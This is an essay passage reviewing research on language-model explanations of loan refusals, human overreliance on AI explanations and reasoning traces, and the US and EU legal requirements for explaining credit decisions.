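None of the 19 differences in accuracy involved Claude or GPT-4.1, but Claude accounted for half of the 34 differences in what letters mentioned. Leaving out protected attributes could also make a weak model do worse. GPT-4o-mini replaced job-offer details in 20 of 38 cases when protected attributes were left out, compared with 6 of 38 when they were included. Only the two most expensive models showed no significant difference between groups, and only when protected attributes were left out.

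Privacy is a more serious obstacle to accurate explanations than price. Van den Bulck and colleagues worry that accurate explanations will go to customers of institutions that can afford them, but at the prices they list, Claude could read a 3,000-token prompt and write a 250-word letter for less than a cent. Using a model like Claude, however, means sending applicants' files to another company. A bank can avoid this by running a small model on its own computers, but small models made most of the mistakes.

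### A reversed explanation

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) examined one letter from a credit system in detail. They trained several models on 32,581 loan applications, averaged the results of SHAP and LIME, and gave the top four factors to phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. In the prompt, they specified whether each factor raised or lowered the risk.

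The applicant was 34, rented a home, earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The system estimated a 94 percent chance of default.

| Factor | Attribution | Text from phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the loan | Raises risk, by far the most | Not mentioned |
| Renting | Raises risk | Raises risk |
| Venture loan | Lowers risk | Raises risk |
| Income | Lowers risk | Raises risk |
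| Age | Lowers risk slightly | Raises risk |

The text reversed the direction of three factors' effects. It also cited age, which wasn't among the four factors listed, so phi-2 must have added it. Omitting the loan's size relative to income seems worse than the reversals, because a loan as large as a year's income is the obvious reason for concern, and its contribution was almost six times that of income. Someone who relied on this text might look for a higher salary when asking for a smaller loan would have made more difference.

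This is a single case, and Pratama and Tseng don't claim to know how often such failures happen. The model is also tiny, and a larger one can do much better, as Claude's 98.6 percent shows. But the case shows that clear instructions and a short list of facts don't guarantee a correct explanation.

### Checking the letter before it goes out

Pratama and Tseng recommend three checks: every factor in the letter must be on the list, every direction must match, and the largest factor must appear. If a letter fails, the bank sends a fixed template instead. The comparison is almost free, as they say of the checks as a whole, but the bank still needs a way to work out from the prose which direction the letter gives. The language model that Van den Bulck and colleagues used for this read 94 of 100 letters without error.

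A bank can also send a faulty letter back for correction. *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which one language model writes an explanation and a second accepts it or returns it for revision. He and Martens tested this kind of correction on 100 explanations, including 20 about credit. Thirty of the 100 had errors in values, signs or ranks. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked and revised them once, six still had errors, and after a second revision three did.

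The researchers deliberately started with the worst of four sets of explanations, which makes the method look a little better than it is. The same model also found the errors and judged whether they were gone. It sometimes raised false alarms, especially when a letter used words such as "slightly" and "minor" that don't make the order of importance clear.

Adding a style reviewer undid most of the benefit, leaving errors in 25 to 28 of the 100 explanations after two revisions. The reviewer suggested grouping similar factors, which changed their order, and sometimes suggested reversing a factor's direction to fit common sense. This is another reason to check the facts after any change of style.

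### Copying reasons and guessing them

In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a language model depends on the attribution. They used loans from the US lender LendingClub, two credit models and three language models, including GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In the first test, the language models received a list of 24 factors in order of importance and had to repeat it. They made one mistake in 3,000 attempts, writing "Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years". This is easier than writing to Dana, because the list contained only names. The models didn't have to state the direction of a factor's effect or write a sentence, which is where the letters in the other studies went wrong.

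In the second test, the language models received the borrower's data and the predicted risk but no attribution, and had to name the four most important factors. Picking four of the 24 factors at random would get 17 percent right on average. For the credit model based on decision trees, the language models got between 10 and 23 percent right. Giving them two worked examples raised this to between 20 and 38 percent.

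Geng and colleagues conclude that language models can serve as an interface to an attribution but can't replace it. The second test supports this well.

An interface may not need fluent prose. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared the simulatability of several kinds of explanation, or how well each helps an observer predict a model's answers. Three small models answered questions about short passages. The observer, GPT-5-mini, saw an explanation of one answer, then predicted the same model's answer to another question about the same passage.

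| Explanation | Gain in correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Fixed template quoting the most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The attribution rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The model's own explanation, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The model's own reasoning, written before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

The fluent version started from the same attribution as the template but was far less useful, perhaps because rewriting lost the passage's exact words. This is a reason for a bank to consider a plain line such as "Debt payments: 45% of income. This lowered your score the most," which is also much easier to check than a paragraph.

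The reasoning written before the answer helped most, but a decision-tree model doesn't produce such reasoning. The advantage of that reasoning may also be inflated, because in one printed example it seems to address the question the observer had to predict. These results come from reading comprehension with a language model as the observer, so it's uncertain whether an applicant would benefit from a template in the same way.

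### If the attribution is wrong

A letter that matches its attribution is still wrong if the attribution is wrong. Pratama and Tseng found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten factors but ranked them differently. LIME's most important factor was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.43, which isn't statistically significant with only eight shared factors.

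SHAP and LIME can disagree without either having failed, because they measure different things. SHAP measures how far each of Dana's details moves her score from the average. LIME changes her details many times, records how the score responds and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the smallest changes. Suppose the score falls steeply as debts approach 40 percent of income and then levels off. SHAP would give Dana's 45 percent a large contribution, but LIME might give it a small one, because going from 45 to 44 barely changes her score. A letter that calls debts "the most important factor" doesn't specify which kind of importance it means.

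Pratama and Tseng also found that income raised the risk for some applicants and lowered it for nearly as many others. They treat this as a sign of instability, though they accept that some of the variation is legitimate. The evidence is weaker than it looks because SHAP compares each applicant with the average, so one would expect income to help some people and hurt others. A better test is to repeat the calculation for the same cases. *NEURON* (2026), a study of a system for explaining medical predictions, did this 30 times and found an average similarity of 0.96 to the original attribution, where 1 means the same pattern. So SHAP can be fairly stable between runs, even if another method would rank the features differently.

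An attribution can also describe the model accurately and still mislead the applicant. In Pratama and Tseng's data, each loan has a grade from A to G, which reflects the borrower's past defaults. The credit models relied on the grade, so the record of past defaults ranked 16th of 17 factors. A letter based on that attribution wouldn't mention a past default, even if the default was the reason for the poor grade.

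Checking the letter can't fix errors in the attribution, but it does stop the language model from adding its own. Suppose an attribution gives the right direction for 90 of 100 factors. If the language model reports 71 percent of directions correctly, about 67 will be right in the letters, including about three where the language model reverses a direction that the attribution had wrong. At 99 percent, about 89 will be right. Almost all the remaining errors come from the attribution, and the bank has to look for those by changing the inputs and rerunning the credit model.

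The bank also needs to do this for any advice in the letter, because value, sign and rank accuracy don't cover advice. Van den Bulck and colleagues print a letter written by Claude that scored 100 percent on all three. It advised a refused applicant to ask for a loan of about 18 months instead of 48, but the attribution covered only the 48-month loan. If Dana's letter advises her to clear her car loan, the bank should first score her file with debt payments at 34 percent of income. A score of 48 would still leave her two points short of approval.

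## Do explanations help people catch wrong answers?

A letter can accurately report a mistaken decision, so someone has to catch the mistake. At Dana's first bank, that is the loan officer's job. Suppose the bonus on Dana's payslip comes every month, so her debt payments really take 40 percent of her income and the model was wrong to recommend refusal. If the officer reads the explanation and still signs the refusal, that is overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong.

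*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* divides the remedies into two main kinds. Some get people to consider the evidence for themselves, and others explain the system so that people learn when to believe it. An explanation works as a remedy only if it makes people reject more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones. An explanation that makes people accept every output more readily will still look successful if the model is usually right. Experiments therefore need to measure how often people accept right and wrong answers separately, and not all of them do.

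### More trust, but no better answers

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people in the United States ten logic problems modelled on the entrance test for US law schools. One quotes Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common, and asks which of five statements is most like it. Participants had to consult a chatbot at least once about each problem before giving their own answer. They saw its reasoning in one of three forms:

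- 187 people saw only the chatbot's answer
- 189 saw a summary of its reasoning together with the answer
- 183 saw the full reasoning trace, then had to press a button to see the answer

The researchers picked problems on which the chatbot got five out of ten right, so someone who copied every answer would score 5.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
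| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the chatbot (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Appeal of using it (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

Summaries made people trust and enjoy the chatbot more but didn't help them solve more problems. GPT-5 produced the answers in both groups, which makes this the cleanest comparison in the study. If the result also holds for lending, a bank that adds summaries to its software should expect its loan officers to like the software more but not to catch more of its mistakes.

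People who saw full traces scored 0.72 of a problem lower than people who saw only the answer. That is about half a standard deviation, usually considered a medium-sized effect. The loss looks larger when both groups are compared with the copying score, which people who saw only the answer beat by 1.18 problems and people who saw full traces beat by 0.46. The second group lost more than half of what human judgement had added.

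It's less certain that the trace itself caused this. GPT-5's traces are hidden, so the full-trace group used gpt-oss-20b instead. The researchers matched the two models' scores on the ten problems, but one model's arguments for its wrong answers may have been more persuasive. The button was another difference, and Fernandes and colleagues expected it to help because it let people form a view before they saw the answer. They didn't test its effect separately.

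All three groups greatly overestimated how well they had done, even though the researchers promised a small bonus for an accurate estimate. The gap was largest with full traces, at 2.44 problems, compared with 1.74 for the answer alone. The full-trace group's estimates were no higher than the other groups', but its members scored lower and didn't notice.

Participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each problem. On average, they were only 5 to 7 points more confident when right than when wrong, and neither summaries nor traces widened that difference. A bank that asked its officers to flag files they felt unsure about would probably miss many bad decisions.

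### How often people accept a wrong answer

Fernandes and colleagues report total scores, which combine mistakes people caught with right answers they spoiled. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, separated the two. They recruited high school graduates to judge whether DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The graduates knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

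The study had five groups of about 25 people. One saw only the answer, one also saw R1's trace, and one saw a summary of the trace in under 250 words. The other two saw post-hoc explanations by another model, DeepSeek-V3. One of these groups saw a one-sided explanation, which argued that the answer was correct, and the other saw a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons why it might be correct and why it might not.

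| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

(The last column comes from the paper's appendix, which fits the other columns better than the slightly different figures in the main text.)

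Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so no format helped much. Even in the best group, people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

"False trust" is the paper's term for the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}$$

For the one-sided explanation, false trust is 58 / (58 + 74) = 43.9 percent. It depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. If only one answer in ten were wrong and people accepted answers at the same rates, false trust would fall to 5.8 / (5.8 + 66.6), or 8 percent, although readers would be no better at spotting mistakes. The rate at which people accept wrong answers is therefore more useful to a bank, whose model presumably isn't wrong half the time.

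### What the significance tests support

In the paper's table, seeing a trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points but barely changed acceptance of wrong ones. This contradicts the abstract's claim that traces and post-hoc explanations make people accept more answers "regardless of their correctness". One-sided explanations fit the claim better, since they raised acceptance by 14 points for right answers and 4 points for wrong ones. False trust was highest when people saw the answer alone, although the introduction claims that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased it compared with the answer alone.

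The significance tests can't settle the matter, because they compare every format with the two-sided explanation and none with the answer alone. Two of the tests bear on whether people caught mistakes:

- The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided explanation as with a two-sided one (p = 0.017).
- The odds of judging an answer correctly were 28 percent lower with the answer alone than with a two-sided explanation (p = 0.032).

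A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the formats worked equally well. With four comparisons for each outcome, one could easily fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck, and neither of these results would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Traces and summaries didn't differ significantly from two-sided explanations on either outcome, and people who saw traces judged answers as accurately as people who saw both sides. The evidence is a promising result from a small study, and it doesn't establish the abstract's claim that the two-sided explanation is the only format that genuinely helps people tell right from wrong.

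### Explanations that seem helpful

Palod and colleagues also asked readers whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Readers said yes 83 percent of the time for one-sided explanations and 56.5 percent of the time for traces, a statistically strong difference. But DeepSeek-V3 wrote the one-sided explanations from only the question and R1's answer, with no information about how R1 reached that answer. This result fits the earlier distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. If Dana's bank asked customers which explanation best described the model's reasoning, they might well choose one written by a model that had no access to that reasoning.

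People who found a trace helpful accepted the answer 87 percent of the time, and 56 percent of their judgements were correct. When they found a trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer only 36 percent of the time, and 67 percent of their judgements were correct. One possible reason is that R1's traces were more muddled on problems it got wrong, so an unhelpful trace was a useful warning. A summary might remove that warning. Readers who found a summary unhelpful also tended to doubt the answer, but only 58 percent of their judgements were correct. The paper doesn't test these differences, and the groups are small, but the results are a reason to keep signs of trouble in summaries, such as a calculation the model had to redo.

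### Arguments on both sides

The summary that kept the doubt about Dana's bonus was already close to a two-sided explanation. It gave reasons to refuse her the loan and a fact that could overturn the refusal, so her loan officer would have something specific to check.

Two-sided explanations can also be much less useful than this. In the paper's printed example, R1 answers a calculus problem correctly, but the prompt requires reasons why the answer might be wrong. DeepSeek-V3 therefore lists possible mistakes, such as forgetting to halve a number, without showing that R1 made any of them. If a bank required objections for every file, its officers might soon stop reading them. It would do better to draw objections from doubts that the trace left unresolved, such as the one about Dana's bonus.

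Readers of the two-sided explanations accepted 67.7 percent of right answers, compared with 75 percent for readers of traces. That difference could be due to chance, but if it's real, making people more careful also makes them doubt more right answers. In lending, the harm an officer does by doubting a right answer depends on the recommendation. Doubting a refusal may waste a phone call, but doubting an approval could delay somebody's house purchase.

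### When readers can work it out themselves

People who saw full traces did worse on the law school problems but made slightly better judgements on the engineering ones. This may be because participants could often beat the chatbot on the law school problems by thinking for themselves, so following its reasoning could make them do worse. On the engineering problems, most people had little else to rely on.

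Palod and colleagues have some evidence for this, because they asked people how well they knew each problem before showing them the model's answer.

| Correct judgements among people who said they | Answer only | Trace | Summary | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knew the answer | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 61.5% |
| might solve it given time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 64.0% |
| couldn't solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 56.7% |

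People did worst with no explanation, except for the few who said they already knew the answer, who did best without one. The results for that small group are the least reliable, and the paper reports no statistical tests for any of these differences.

An experienced loan officer is in some ways like the people in the top row. The officer could form an independent view from Dana's payslips and debts in a few minutes, and a long trace might make that harder. Dana is harder to classify because she knows her own finances better than anyone at the bank, but doesn't know the guideline or how often the bank makes exceptions.

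### Finding a planted mistake

Lim and colleagues varied how the reasoning was laid out while keeping the problem and the final answer the same. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and kept only the problems it got right in all six. They then planted a single mistake in some of the solutions, either a wrong calculation or a claim that contradicted the problem. Fifty people, recruited mainly through announcements in university classes, looked for the mistakes. Each saw the same problem in all six formats, in random order.

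| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms on correct solutions | Planted mistake located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Smaller problems solved in order | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

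The most popular format began with a plan, but readers located only 57 percent of the mistakes in it, compared with nearly all of them in plain steps. In Dana's case, plain steps would add 450 and 1,350, divide by 4,000, compare the result with 40 percent and look for grounds for an exception. A version with a plan would first list the stages of establishing her income, assessing her debts and considering exceptions, then do the same sums. The plan looks orderly, but it adds text for the officer to read without adding any figures to check.

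When asked which format best supported critical evaluation, 16 of the 50 people chose the one that splits the task into smaller problems, and only six chose plain steps. Yet the format with smaller problems produced the most false alarms. Its readers located real mistakes almost as well as readers of plain steps, so it may have made people suspicious in general, even where there was no mistake.

Each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, so each row is based on at most 50 judgements. The false-alarm rates of 7.7 and 20.8 percent are consistent with 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 24, a difference of three judgements. The preferences of 26 and 22 percent differ by only two people, 13 versus 11. The gap between plain steps and plans in locating mistakes, 95.5 to 57.1 percent, is much harder to attribute to chance, although the main text reports no significance tests.

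The task was also easier than an officer's. Participants were looking for a mistake, and every mistake was visible in the text. An officer working through a pile of refusals isn't prompted to look for one, and no layout would help the officer notice that a postcode affected the decision if it wasn't in the explanation.

### Sources and contradictions

An explanation can also give readers a way to check it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with the help of an invented model called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's responses in advance and varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources. Every participant saw all the combinations.

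Explanations made people rely more on Theta both when it was right and when it was wrong. Palod and colleagues describe the same pattern in their abstract, and this larger experiment supports it. The explanations in this study gave supporting details for the answer, so they were most like the one-sided explanations in the smaller study. Explanations and sources also each made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. That could matter for Dana, because the officer would discover the mistake about her bonus only by asking her employer.

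Sources raised people's reliance on Theta's answers when they were right, though less than explanations did, and lowered it when they were wrong. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when they got no explanation. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so this result may be partly due to those particular questions.

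A summariser that tidies up contradictions would remove this clue, for instance by keeping only one of the two incomes in Dana's trace.

### What happened when doctors saw citations

Professionals may respond to sources differently. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites medical literature. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. They first answered alone, then saw the system's answer and citations, rated whether each citation supported the answer, and could change their own answers.

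The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so the system helped much more often than it hurt. To find out how well the doctors judged the system, Chanda and colleagues looked at cases where the doctor and the system disagreed and one of them was right.

| | At least one citation seemed to support the system | No citation seemed to |
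|---|---|---|
| System right, doctor adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| System wrong, doctor kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Citations helped doctors accept good advice, but also made them more likely to accept bad advice. When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when no citation seemed to support it.

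The experiment doesn't prove that citations caused this. Every doctor saw citations, and the doctors judged whether each one was supportive. Doctors already inclined to believe the system may have rated its citations more generously. The wrong answers that citations seemed to support may also have been the most tempting ones. The second row is based on only 48 decisions.

These results are easier to reconcile with those of Kim and colleagues if a source helps only when it shows the reader that something is wrong. Suppose the explanation of Dana's refusal links to the contract that sets her salary at €4,000. The officer opens it, sees that the figure is correct and feels reassured. But the mistake is in the treatment of the bonus, and the officer needs next month's payslip to see that. A bank that adds sources should include documents that could contradict the decision as well as those that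 support it.

Other work with clinicians tests explanations more directly. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which biased recommendations from an AI system made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues on skin diagnoses. When given explanations, lay people were more inclined to follow the AI system, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its wrong advice. If lending is similar, the same explanation might be safer for a loan officer to use than for Dana.

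### Ease of reading taken for truth

Psychologists have proposed that people take the ease of reading something as a sign that it's true, or that they have understood it. If so, an easy-to-read explanation would make people more confident in an answer without giving them any reason to be. Fernandes and colleagues favour this account of their results, which is known as processing fluency.

They support it with a statistical analysis of the questionnaires. Summaries and traces both made the chatbot more appealing, and people who found it more appealing overestimated their scores by more. Trust made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for appeal. The effect of appeal is modest, however. Converted from the paper's standardised units, it is roughly 0.14 of the extra 0.70 problems by which the full-trace group overestimated its score. People also rated the chatbot after finishing,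 so those who thought they had done well may have liked it more for that reason.

Two other findings don't fit this account well. The three groups' estimates didn't differ significantly, but if pleasant text makes people feel they have done well, the groups that saw it should have given higher ones. Full traces also raised trust and appeal as much as summaries did, even though Bhambri and colleagues found that traces can be hard to read. People may have been responding to an impression of thoroughness, which a long trace can give even when it is hard to read. Some participants didn't examine the reasoning closely. About 35 percent of the full-trace group described using the chatbot mainly as a source of answers, and one person wrote that they "just followed exactly what it suggested".

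### The cost of checking

The other account is that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they expect to gain from it. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes the answer easy to check. An officer will compare 45 percent with a guideline of 40 if both figures are on the screen, but may not search forty pages of notes for a bonus.

The two recent papers both attribute this idea to a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, but they interpret it in nearly opposite ways. Fernandes and colleagues take it to predict that explanations requiring effort will reduce overreliance, so they count the poor results from full traces as evidence against it. Lim and colleagues take it to mean that people check an answer only when doing so takes little enough effort. By that reading, long traces should help little, which fits the poor results.

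The second reading fits several of the other results. Readers found planted mistakes most reliably in plain steps, which contain little besides what needs checking. A contradiction is easy to notice because both halves are in the text. One participant in the full-trace group complained that the chatbot's responses were "so incredibly long", and another asked it to write something shorter and simpler. But none of these experiments varied only the effort of checking. Fernandes and colleagues suggest doing so by comparing problems whose answers people can verify with one click to problems whose answers they can't. They also suggest varying how smoothly a text reads without changing its length, which would test the other reading.

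What a bank should do depends on which account is correct. If smooth prose is the problem, plainer wording would help. If the problem is the effort of checking, polished wording does little harm, and the bank should put the figures and documents an officer needs next to the claims they support.

### Making people think first

Both accounts suggest asking people for their own view before they see the model's. Fernandes and colleagues recommend this, partly because some of their participants did it unprompted. About 21 percent of those who saw full traces and 29 percent of those who saw summaries said they reached an answer first and then compared it with the chatbot's. When the answers differed, one of these participants checked the chatbot's reasoning and kept their own answer if the reasoning didn't persuade them.

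The dermatology study shows that answering before seeing the system's answer is not enough by itself. Every physician did this, and they still gave up right answers in most of the cases where a citation seemed to support the system's mistake. The study had no group that saw the system's answer straight away, so we can't tell whether answering first protected the physicians at all.

Telling people to monitor their own thinking may not help much either. Participants in the law school experiment who said they planned, monitored and evaluated more when working with AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did. A bank would learn more from an officer's decisions than from a questionnaire about how carefully the officer makes them. It could add a few files with known mistakes to the officer's normal work and count how many the officer catches.

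### From exam questions to refused loans

Unlike an exam question, a loan decision often has no correct answer. If Dana's bonus is monthly, the model made a factual mistake about her income. But two experienced officers might disagree about whether 14 months in a job should prevent an exception. The experiments are much more relevant to factual mistakes than to judgements like this.

In two of the experiments, the model was also wrong half the time, which gave people good reason to be suspicious. A bank's model should be wrong much less often, and an officer who has just approved forty sound recommendations may read the next explanation less carefully than someone paid for each correct judgement. If so, officers would accept a larger share of wrong answers than these participants did.

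Dana also differs from the participants because the decision is about her. She can spot a wrong figure for her own debts at a glance, which a stranger couldn't do even with an explanation. She also wants the mortgage, so a persuasive letter may sway her less than it would sway someone judging a physics problem. But she can't overrule the bank, so for her, overreliance means believing a mistaken refusal and giving up when a complaint would have succeeded. The opposite error is to spend months fighting a correct refusal.

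An experiment closer to her situation would give people refusal letters based on their own finances. Some would rest on a mistake, such as counting a loan the person has already paid off, and the rest would be sound. Researchers could then compare letter formats by how many people contested the mistaken refusals and how many contested the sound ones.

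## What does the law require an explanation to contain?

Dana can contest a mistaken refusal only if the bank tells her enough about it. US credit law would entitle her to the specific main reasons. EU data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of how an automated system reached a decision about them, and the AI Act will extend a similar right to decisions that a person makes with a system's help. US credit law and EU data protection law both call for the real reasons, but neither prescribes a way to check reasons written by a language model.

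### The American refusal notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending. Under the Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* says this notice is meant to make lending decisions more transparent and help protect applicants from discrimination.

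The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Under Regulation B, citing the lender's internal standards or policies is insufficient, so "you did not meet our lending criteria" is not enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, publishes an official commentary on these rules. Its *Comment for 1002.9* doesn't set a required or maximum number of reasons, but advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". A lender that uses a scoring system can't rely on this advice to leave out a principal reason.

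A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of inquiries about the applicant. These factors explain the score, but the lender must still give its reasons for refusing the loan.

Under the commentary, a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, and can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". For Dana, "debt payments compared with income" and "length of employment" would probably be enough, though she wouldn't learn from them that the bank had left out her bonus.

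### How a lender picks the main reasons

For scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable methods. The lender can identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who barely passed. Suppose Dana's second bank used a simple points system, and her points added up to the same 37.

| Factor | Dana | All applicants | People who just passed |
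|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments | 10 | 40 | 16 |
| Time in job | 8 | 16 | 18 |
| Missed payments | 19 | 14 | 16 |
| Total | 37 | 70 | 50 |

Dana falls furthest behind all applicants on debts, by 30 points. But she falls furthest behind people who barely passed on time in the job, by 10 points, because in this example people who pass despite heavy debts have usually been in their jobs for years. The notice would name debts and time in the job either way, since there are only three factors. If there were dozens, a factor could rank in the top four by one method but not the other, and the lender may choose either method.

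The commentary also accepts any other method with substantially similar results, but doesn't mention SHAP. In this points system, SHAP would give −30, −8 and +5, the same differences as the comparison with all applicants. It's less clear whether SHAP's results are similar enough when factors interact, as debts and time in the job do in the second bank's actual model.

A reasoning model is harder to classify. The commentary contrasts scoring systems with judgmental ones, in which the reasons must relate to factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". A language model that reads Dana's file and recommends refusal doesn't award points and isn't a person. If a loan officer then makes the final decision, the rules for combined systems may apply. Under those rules, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed, or from both stages if the first was inconclusive. The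 bank would therefore need to know whether the model or the officer actually made the decision.

### The two withdrawn circulars

The CFPB once offered more guidance on complex models. Its *Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. An endnote added that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the methods' accuracy. The law firm Greenberg Traurig took the circular to mean that the CFPB would not accept a generic statement that an applicant had failed to meet the lender's own standards. A second circular, 2023-03, covered how to use the sample forms for these notices properly.

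Neither circular is still in effect, because the bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*. The bureau said it withdrew them mainly because its policy was now to avoid issuing guidance. It didn't dispute the content of any of them, and it planned to review whether to reinstate some.

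After the withdrawal, a lender must still give accurate and specific reasons, even if it doesn't understand its model, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B. But the bureau no longer has a published position on validating post-hoc explanations, which was the part of the circulars most relevant to letters written by a language model. The commentary requires reasons to be accurate without explaining how a lender should establish that.

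Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* lists three major changes. None concerns the content of the notice, but one affects what an applicant can do with it. The CFPB now maintains that the Act doesn't cover disparate impact, which is when a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group. Suppose a US lender's notice told Dana that her postcode had counted against her. Under the new rule, she could not prove discrimination just by showing that the lender's use of postcodes hurt one ethnic group more than others.

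### A refusal over €10 a month

The leading European case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

CK relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The article entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to provide this information, but the agency argued that a trade secret exempted it from disclosing more than it already had. The agency had told CK that it gave certain data about her equal weight. The score and other information it sent her indicated that her credit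 was very good, which is hard to reconcile with the decision to refuse her.

A Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert's list had four items:

- the personal data that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer.

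The Court of Justice didn't adopt this list in its judgment of 27 February 2025. It held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation is meant to let people give their view of a decision and contest it, which they can't do without understanding the reasons. It must let them see which of their data the system used, and the system's complexity doesn't excuse a failure to explain it.

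The Court also suggested that, for a credit profile, the national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. The bank might tell Dana, for example, that it would have approved her application if her debt payments had been 40 percent of her income.

### Plain language

Article 12(1) of the GDPR requires information under Article 15 to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and to use clear and plain language. The article sets no word limit or reading grade, so a bank can't prove it has complied by reporting a Flesch–Kincaid score.

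The Court compared how different language versions of the GDPR express "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese words emphasise that the information is useful, the Romanian word that it is relevant, and the Spanish and Polish words that it is important. The English and German words can also mean that it is easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. On that reading, a letter that is easy to read but gives Dana nothing she can use would fail, and so would a complete account that she couldn't follow.

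The right is strongest for decisions that a system makes without human involvement. In an earlier judgment, on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that an automated credit score can itself be such a decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that this happens when another company "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to deal with someone. It's less clear how this applies to Dana's bank, where an officer signs the refusal. Similar reasoning could apply if the officer approves whatever the model recommends, but the bank may not owe Dana this explanation if the officer really weighs the file.

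### When the explanation contains a secret

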